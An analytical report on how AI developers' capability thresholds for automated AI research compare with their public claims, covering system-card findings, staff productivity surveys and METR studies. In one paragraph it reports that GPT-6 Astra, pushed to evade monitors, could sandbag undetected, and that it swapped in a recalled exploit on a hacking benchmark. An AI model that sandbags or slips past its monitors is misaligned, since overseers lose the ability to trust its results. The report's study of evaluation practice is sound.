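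Opus 4's score was useful evidence that it could not do an entry-level researcher's whole job, since a model that cannot do an afternoon's optimisation is unlikely to manage that. When later models passed, Anthropic took this to mean only that the test could no longer rule out their having crossed the threshold, not that they had crossed it. The finding for those models therefore had to rest on other evidence.

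### Who makes the judgment

The company itself makes the threshold judgment in every case. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to treat the safeguards as sufficient, and the leadership decides. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes of Anthropic's process, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

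Outside testers contribute to these assessments, but their role is limited. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of its own tests. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and signed off on the version in the system card. This process was a useful check on whether Anthropic's account was consistent, but it was far from an independent measurement.

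### Anthropic's findings from May 2025 to November 2026

The basis for the judgment has changed since the early findings. Anthropic placed Opus 4 below its threshold for an entry-level researcher while the model was still missing some pass marks. The judgment was less simple by November 2025, when Anthropic named software engineering as one of the most prominent strengths of Opus 4.5 in the model's system card. By then, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to separate them.

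Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests in February 2026. Anthropic still reported the scores but said they no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its finding that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher rested mainly on a survey of its staff, so it reflected the opinions of people who worked with the model more than test results.

In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview against its new threshold, which concerns the pace of progress. It concluded that the speed-up from AI was "well short of" a doubling. It said it placed the model below the threshold mainly because staff had tried to automate their daily work with it, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers. Anthropic also said it was less confident in this judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

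The finding of "well short of" does not fit well with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for the same model. By Greenblatt's rough formula, a true fourfold uplift would bring overall progress most of the way to a doubling. The finding makes more sense if Anthropic did not treat the fourfold figure as a measure of researcher uplift either.

In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained". In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, Anthropic rated the model's research abilities on a par with those of Mythos 5. It found that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

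One passage in the June card is closer to the public account. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Anthropic on "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Because of this ability, Anthropic had made Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, less effective at helping outsiders build frontier language models, and it did not show users when this happened. The passage is consistent with a finding below the threshold, because models can speed up their own development by much less than a factor of two. But Anthropic evidently thought the effect was large enough to keep from its competitors.

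In September, Anthropic rated Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "well below" its human researchers and engineers and said the pace of progress was in line with the trend. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and did not declare the threshold crossed.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards, followed on November 9. Anthropic again judged that its threshold for automated research had not been met. Mowshowitz disagreed, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9. He accepted the company's findings on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment.

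### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's findings

OpenAI's finding on GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 came from a set of tests that the company has since replaced. One of them, Monorepo-Bench, was close to saturation. Another, OPQA, asked models about research problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. OpenAI reviewed the test and found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

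Because of the flaw in OPQA, a low score on it may understate a model's ability. If a quarter of the questions had no reachable answer, a perfect model would score 75%, and readers unaware of the flaw would mistake the missing 25% for inability. OpenAI has not said how many questions were affected. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have been below the High threshold, but the evidence for that was weaker than it looked at the time.

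OpenAI also judged GPT-6 Astra to be below High in September, when its results included the newer tests and the 78% score on debugging. Two months later, it determined that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets the High threshold for self-improvement, while the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this determination in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging", but doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the cases where they mattered most.

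OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model meeting the High threshold that it is deploying *externally*, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier. The September finding, "does not reach High", could apply equally to a model years from the threshold and to one whose successor crosses it two months later, so the score of 78% gave a better idea of the distance.

Google DeepMind's published findings have followed a similar pattern, at least up to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The company used RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, on which a score of 1 roughly matches a human expert's reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human solution. Google DeepMind still found the average below its alert threshold,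 the score at which it would start to treat a critical level as near.

So a model that beat the reference solution on average was still below the alert threshold. A company could reasonably demand a wide margin on these tests, because seven or so self-contained tasks are a small part of research. But a model below the threshold is not necessarily worse than a human expert at the test.

### Claims and findings side by side

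The table pairs each finding with a public statement the same company made around the same time about the model or about its own use of AI. It leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, whose card contains no low finding.

| Month | Model | Public claim | Finding in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | World's best coding model | Below the entry-level researcher threshold |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best model for coding and agents | Below the same threshold, with tests near saturation |
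| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "Instrumental in creating itself" | Below High |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI writes "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code (January) | Below the entry-level researcher threshold, but hard to rule out |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AI writes half of Google's new code (late 2025) | Below the alert threshold |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Staff about four times as productive | "Well short of" a doubling of progress |
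| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Trained a science model with "only high-level human input" | Below the threshold |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Most advanced models for coding and knowledge work | "Well below" human researchers |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Below High |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | "Otherwise-infeasible" software migrations | Threshold not triggered |

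Four things might explain these gaps. The threshold may require more than coding. People at the company may be choosing and directing the agent's work. The test may have been run with a weaker harness, less time or an earlier version of the model. Or the test may have been too easy to measure the model's full ability.

### What the thresholds ask for

Several of the pairs are consistent because the claim and the card compare the model with different things. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) called them "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work", which compared them with other models, while the card compared them with Anthropic's researchers. The best coding model in the world can be well below a good researcher, and in May 2025 it certainly was. The same explanation applies to Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

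The difference between coding and research also applies to claims about the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's old threshold required a model to be able to do an entry-level researcher's whole job, but a researcher whose code Claude writes still has to decide what to run and whether to believe the result. Google's figure is even less informative about research ability because it covers the whole company.

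For Mythos Preview, the explanation is that a large gain in productivity need not double the pace of overall progress. This holds provided the real gain was less than fourfold, as Greenblatt thought.

It works less well for OpenAI, because its High threshold requires little beyond engineering, so a model can reach it by being a good assistant. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.3-Codex gave this kind of assistance by helping to debug its own training and diagnose its own test results, though it did not quantify the help.

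GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain this way. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's own slogan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Such a system should be able to do the work of a mid-career research engineer, but OpenAI placed Astra below that level in its system card. It seems likely both that "the AGI era" was a loose phrase for a period that is only beginning and that the test was too hard for the threshold it was meant to represent.

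### Who chooses and steers the work

Most of the public claims describe people and models working together, often explicitly. In June, for example, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, with "only high-level human input", had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. "High-level input" could mean a single sentence naming the goal, or that a scientist picked a problem known to be promising, chose the measure of success and checked progress every few days.

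METR (2026) found that on an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks. When a scientist supplies the measure of success, the model does not have to choose one. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, which is compatible with the result Anthropic advertised.

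The November claims fit the same description. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models "helped our engineers complete" the software migrations. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. That is an extraordinary feat, but the models had an existing proof to work from and a checker that showed at each point whether their work was right, neither of which is available when deciding which experiment to run next.

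In its launch material for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a model that goes ahead with sensible assumptions on routine matters but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. An engineer who gets a lot out of Astra is therefore still making those decisions, by design.

How much a model's need for steering explains depends on the threshold. Anthropic's threshold can be met by two routes. One requires models that could fully substitute for its research staff, and a model that needs steering can't do that, however useful it is. The other requires only that progress has doubled, and a company could double its progress with models that people steer all day. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't require independence either, since even the best human assistant takes direction. The need for steering therefore explains why Mythos 5 fell short of substituting for researchers. It also explains why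 GPT-5.3-Codex did worse alone in a test than with OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't justify the finding that the model fell short of High.

### Harness, time and model version

The clearest evidence that test conditions matter comes from Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's tests asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new experimental harness but less than half that with the standard one, so the standard harness understated what the model could do.

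OpenAI acknowledges that its scores for GPT-6 Astra are "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that longer runs, more prompting or a different harness could bring out more. Some of the limits in its self-improvement tests are tight. PostTrainBench Lite allows five hours, half the original test's limit. MLE-Bench Revised ranks Astra's solutions against a set that OpenAI generated with a harness that uses extra computing power, but OpenAI tests Astra without that harness. Using it would presumably give a better estimate of the most Astra could do for the company's researchers.

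The same card describes a more determined effort to test Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 copies working under it. Astra spent 29 hours finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a web browser. When experts noticed that this version of the browser lacked some protections, Astra took another 12 hours to break the official release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the top level, and below High for self-improvement. The difference in capability is probably smaller than it appears from these ratings, because the two assessments involved very different amounts of effort, though Astra may still be better at breaking into software than at research.

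Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, could also produce a low score. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without the monitors noticing, though OpenAI does not report that it did so on the self-improvement tests. OpenAI also thinks some of the hacking benchmark scores may be too high because, in one benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw from memory and used that instead.

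Weak test conditions explain a good part of the discrepancy between claims and card findings for Astra, but less of it for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help build it, whereas the card covers the finished model. If the version made a difference, the model should have done better in the tests than it did at work.

Test conditions also can't explain much about Anthropic's findings after Opus 4.6, because those rested mainly on use inside the company, where staff had the best harness available. Timing did affect METR's contribution to the November card. METR's (2026) observations on Mythos 5.2 are about an early snapshot and date from September 23, almost seven weeks before publication. METR called the model a substantial step up on tasks whose results can be checked. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain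 about this. METR wrote this before finishing its much deeper study of the company, and refers readers to that study for its broader view.

### Tests that have reached their ceiling

A saturated test produces high scores, so it can't directly cause a low finding, but it no longer provides useful evidence of whether a model is below the threshold. Saturation is the most important of the four explanations for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The public claims and the test scores both suggested a very capable model, and Anthropic still reached a low finding because it had turned to other evidence. The company may well have been right about both models, but a reader who assumed that a low finding meant low scores would have been badly misled.

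The ceiling doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because the model left nine of the 41 debugging problems unsolved. Some tests, however, have a ceiling in their scoring. PostTrainBench Lite gives the same top score to any model that matches or surpasses the professionally finished version, so it can't detect a model that is better than the professionals.

Independent testers have had the same problem. METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tests in January and re-estimated 14 models, but the new set already had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In June it gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a limit. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. It relied instead on the trend in earlier models and a little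 extra information from Anthropic.

METR responded in November with new and much harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models on work relevant to AI research, and its full title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

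In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which is the kind of work METR's researchers do. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results support the low findings more than any score on a coding test could. Designing a good test is research work, and it's hard to see how a model that never produces a useful one could replace the people who do. The results also fit the explanation that people inside the companies are supplying the judgment. The split probably comes from training. Developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier to apply when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it takes months to learn whether a new research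 direction was a good one.

Harder tests have their own problems, though. Measuring a time horizon requires knowing how long a task takes a person, and timing several people on a task that lasts weeks is slow and expensive, so testers have to estimate more of the durations. Errors in those estimates make the measured time horizon wrong too. Open-ended tasks have no automatic grader, so scores depend on the taste of whoever grades them. Scores of zero, like perfect scores, also hide differences between models. If no model designs a useful test, the result can't show whether this year's models are closer to doing so than last year's, and the first warning might be a model that does it well.

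A single number can also be misread as a summary of all of a model's abilities. A model with a time horizon of several days on programming tasks may fail at a judgment that takes a good researcher an hour. When models were bad at both programming and research judgment, one scale was a fair guide to either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, but he said that a fuller understanding would require much more of this testing.

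### The November pair

None of the four explanations fully accounts for the gap for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They do account for the claims in the launch announcement, because engineers chose the migrations and a computer could check the mathematics. But Anthropic's threshold can also be met by the pace of progress, and the company changed its position on that within a day. It did not treat the threshold as met in its November 9 system card, but declared it met in an amended securities filing the next day.

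Anthropic based the declaration on a forecast, not on a sudden change in test scores, so the finding depended on how the company read the trend and when it chose to announce its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's models from July were past the same early warning point.

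## Surveys of developers' own staff

As its tests became too easy for new models, Anthropic relied more on surveys of its employees. It asked them how much more productive the model made them, and their estimates were high enough to support its public claims. It also asked whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Most said no, and Anthropic cited those answers in its system cards as evidence that the model was below the autonomy threshold.

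### The questions and the answers

In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, most recruited from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then estimated their productivity gain. The median estimate was 100%, meaning twice as productive, and the mean was 220%. Two participants described the model, with caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

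Anthropic planned to count the survey as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher and the median gain was below threefold. This rule was lenient, since the survey could still have counted as such evidence if eight of the 18 participants had said that the model could already do a junior researcher's entire job, though Anthropic also planned to consider their comments.

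In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6, this time including infrastructure and maintenance staff instead of concentrating on heavy users. The median gain was again 100%, and answers ranged from 30% to 700%. The company also changed the replacement question to ask whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its harness and tools.

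Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought such a replacement was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, but said it would expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of the company's research areas.

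In Anthropic's April survey about Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its harness. Anthropic didn't follow up with these five, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It called the results "consistent with" the model not being a replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being a replacement, and he thought they did not. He is right, but the survey is still some evidence that the model wasn't a replacement, because if it could do a junior researcher's whole job, more than one in 18 of the people using it would probably have noticed.

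Staff gave similar reasons for all three models. They said Opus 4.5 was excellent at well-specified tasks but lacked a person's grasp of the overall goal. Opus 4.6 seemed to them to have enough "raw power" for a researcher's work, but they said it could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguity or tell which of the company's priorities mattered when making a trade-off. Respondents made the same two complaints about Mythos Preview and said it was also weak at checking its work.

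Anthropic later published a longer survey about Mythos Preview in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reports that most respondents did not expect a full replacement, but they gave the model almost even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it could probably manage week-long tasks with a clear scope. He also notes an extreme gap between what they thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months. Their answers to the replacement question therefore depend in good part on how much they expect from a better harness, which they have not yet seen.

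Anthropic ran two larger surveys on productivity. In August 2025, 132 of its engineers and researchers reported a 50% gain, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. In March 2026, it polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that the model roughly quadrupled their output.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported productivity, compared with no AI = 1 | Said the model could replace a junior researcher |
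|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 | – |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Median 2, mean 3.2 | 0 |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16, mixed roles | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 | 5 at first, reported as 0 |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median about 4 | – |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | 18 | – | 1 already, 4 at even odds within three months |

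The surveys are a poor guide to the trend because the respondents and the questions kept changing. For example, the median reported gain was the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but most of the first group were heavy users, who tend to report larger gains. The second group may therefore have gained more from Opus 4.6 than they would have from Opus 4.5.

The two sets of answers about Mythos Preview are also hard to reconcile. If a researcher produces four times as much with the model, it adds as much output as three more people like that researcher. Yet most of the people Anthropic asked thought the model was unlikely to become the equal of even one junior colleague. Both could be true if the model works very fast under direction and badly without it. Alternatively, the fourfold figure may be too high, or staff may have been comparing the model with a better junior researcher than the threshold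 requires.

### METR's review of the February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on the 16 answers to its Opus 4.6 survey to argue that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. From that, it drew the much broader conclusion that the model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR examined this argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) identifies several problems with the survey. One of the lesser problems was that it had only 16 respondents. A more serious one was that the lowest possible answer to the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand would have ticked the same box as someone who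 thought it was 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though the risk would have been far from very low.

Three features of the wording may also have pushed answers down. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the stronger safeguards that Anthropic would have needed if the model had crossed the threshold. Staff read in the first line that their answers were one of the main inputs to that decision. The replacement question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor.

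METR also thought that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but it saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Anthropic had only gone back to those whose answers suggested a higher risk, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" might also have misread the question, but nobody checked.

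One of the five never withdrew the higher answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR wrote a second version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would correct this.

METR's other main objection was that even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not settle whether AI could greatly speed up research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could accelerate enormously even though AI could not replace a single researcher. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain why a low finding on AI research should reassure anyone about research in other dangerous fields.

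METR rejected most of Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. But it also had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating an important field of research. This offers little reassurance about future models, because a company has no evidence from public use when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

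Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but asked for no redactions. METR's criticism is severe enough that the veto right does not seem to have softened it much.

### What went up fourfold

When Anthropic first reported the fourfold figure in April, it said that it had surveyed technical staff about their productivity compared with having no AI, and that the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4. It said it took the result seriously and that the result matched the company's own experience. It did not publish the survey question.

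Greenblatt was concerned that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what had gone up fourfold, partly because the answer could change his forecast substantially. In Redwood Research's critique, he wrote that a serial uplift of 4 would move his median forecast for a milestone he calls "Automated Coder" from about four years away to about 1.3 years. He thought an uplift of 4 was very unlikely, and his own guess was 1.55. But the survey was almost the only direct public evidence about a model that Anthropic had not released publicly, and he could not tell whether staff had spent an hour or ten seconds on the question.

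He wrote in a comment on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he had guessed about 1.3 for Opus 4.5. He accepts that there has been an increase, but a far smaller one than in the corresponding staff medians, which were 2 and 4. His guesses are not measurements either, and draw partly on conversations with Anthropic employees and on his own use of the models.

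A reader of the forum version suggested another reason why the speedups individuals reported might not make the company as a whole faster. If a model speeds up the slowest step in a process fourfold, the whole process only becomes as fast as the next slowest step allows. The same thing happens within one person's job, but people who have just got a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their week and now take minutes. They haven't yet noticed which tasks now hold them up. Greenblatt agreed with the point about companies but doubted that it was the main reason the true figure was lower.

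In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that people had overlooked. In the Opus 4.6 survey, it likewise questioned only the people who had rated the model highly.

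Anthropic published more about the poll in the system card for Opus 4.7, which Greenblatt welcomed. In June, *When AI builds itself* explained that staff had estimated how much output they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models at all, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This question is better than the April description suggested, because it excludes projects that staff took on only because AI made them easy. It still doesn't measure serial uplift, since a researcher can produce four times as many experiments and charts on the same project without being worth four times as much to the company.

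The company also said it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower" than fourfold, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the subtleties of the question and because METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still found the overall claim plausible and believed that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. That description is consistent with a true figure of 3 but not with Greenblatt's 1.55, so he and Anthropic still disagree.

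They also disagree about what an uplift of 4 implies. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical, since his own formula gives about 5.3. He allowed that the estimate might be reasonable if Anthropic meant a score of 40 on a survey that mostly measured impressions. But on that reading, the poll shouldn't be presented publicly as strong evidence of a fourfold gain.

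### Faster work and more valuable work

METR tested how much the wording of questions matters by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and founders, and about half regularly used Claude Code. METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, which measures speed. It also asked in three different ways how much more value they were producing with AI, defined as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

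The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value, the medians of the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had expected speed to come out higher, because people use AI for tasks that would have been slow to do by hand but were never very important. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and gets no help with the rest of their work. Their speed-up is

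$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

So a person whose main work went no faster could truthfully report a gain close to Anthropic's fourfold median. The wording of Anthropic's poll would exclude the website if it was a separate project, but not if it was a page for browsing the results of an experiment the researcher would have run anyway.

If Anthropic's staff were answering in terms of speed, and the gap between speed and value is the same for them as for the people METR surveyed, a fourfold speed-up would be a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times. This calculation is crude because METR's respondents did different work with different models. But the resulting estimate of the model's value to a researcher is clearly below 4 and still above Greenblatt's 1.55.

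The answers about value may also be too high. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group METR examined. This may be because they knew of METR's trial in early 2025, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, and adjusted their answers to account for such errors. They may instead have adjusted too much, or do work in which AI helps less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

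METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the three questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. It was suspicious of two more, because what they described did not match what agents can do, and it could not judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value.

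Respondents seemed to find the value questions hard to answer. METR wrote two of them to be roughly equivalent, asking how many months the same work would have taken without AI and what fraction of the value people would have produced without it, but the answers differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and more than a third of the participants were academics or doctoral students, so the medians can't be treated as estimates for AI companies.

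### What to ask, and whom

For the replacement question, METR recommends letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Anthropic could improve its follow-ups by questioning some people who gave low answers as well as those who gave high ones. Because a doubling of progress can meet Anthropic's current threshold, the company needs to ask about speeding up research as well as about replacing researchers.

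For productivity surveys, METR mainly advises defining the quantity carefully and asking about value. It would rather ask managers or people who study productivity than the employees doing the work, because managers are closer to deciding what AI tools are worth paying for. Greenblatt would ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift in detail and are interested in forecasting AI. He cares more about reaching them than about getting an unbiased sample.

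Managers can see what a team delivers, but they may not know which parts of the work AI made easier. Employees who follow AI forecasting closely may already have a view about how fast progress should be going, and their answers would partly reflect it. A company could reasonably ask a broad sample of researchers where the model fails in their own work, and ask a smaller group that has studied the definitions and seen the other records for the single company-wide figure.

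Greenblatt would also prefer that an outside group run the survey and ask the same questions at every AI company. METR wants to repeat its survey inside the major companies and resurvey the same people over time. On one of the three questions, its median respondent estimated a value gain of 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027, so next year's answers can show whether people's forecasts match what they later report.

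METR would also like the answers to have real consequences. Its median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit goes to employers. It proposes asking employers how much they would accept to lose the tools, then taking the tools away from some people for a month.

METR's list of earlier surveys of comparable engineers and researchers includes none by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The gap is notable for OpenAI because its High threshold, which uses a mid-career engineer as a comparison, is almost a survey question already. In one of its value questions, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. OpenAI could similarly ask its researchers and their managers whether they would rather keep the model or get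 a human assistant.

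## Experiments and field studies of AI-assisted work

Staff can misjudge how much AI helps them, and a survey can't show how large their error is. Measuring it requires comparing what people finish with AI to what they, or similar people, finish without it. The main recent studies that make this comparison all took place outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so their results may not hold for those companies' staff.

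### METR's trial in early 2025

METR distrusts self-reports largely because of its own randomized trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes how 16 experienced developers listed real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the 246 tasks took about two hours each. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, an AI code editor.

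On average, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. Machine learning experts and economists were further off, predicting cuts of 38% and 39%. The developers' forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly accurate, so they misjudged the effect of AI even though they could estimate the relative length of tasks.

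Screen recordings show that when the developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They also produced 47% more lines per forecast hour of work, which would count as a gain if output were measured in lines of code.

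The trial was evidence against claims of large speed-ups in early 2025, but it doesn't show what today's models can do. Its setting is still relevant because engineers at an AI company also know a large codebase well, and the developers in the trial slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with.

The developers thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure, so nobody knows whether such errors have shrunk as the tools have improved. If Anthropic's staff were off by the same factor in March 2026, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.7. An error of that size would not account for all of a fourfold gain, though the factor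 may well be different for other people and better models.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect. When METR published these numbers in February 2026, it warned that they were unreliable and said it would change the study's design.

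The main problem was that more developers were declining to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

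Leaving out even one such task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, or by 52%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. The trial also missed some developers entirely, because those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline to take part.

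METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers, though it expects the bias to be limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from its data. Some of the missing savings may also come from tasks that nobody would have done without AI, which would make those savings less valuable than they appear.

METR had other trouble with its measurements. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something unrelated while waiting for an agent, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

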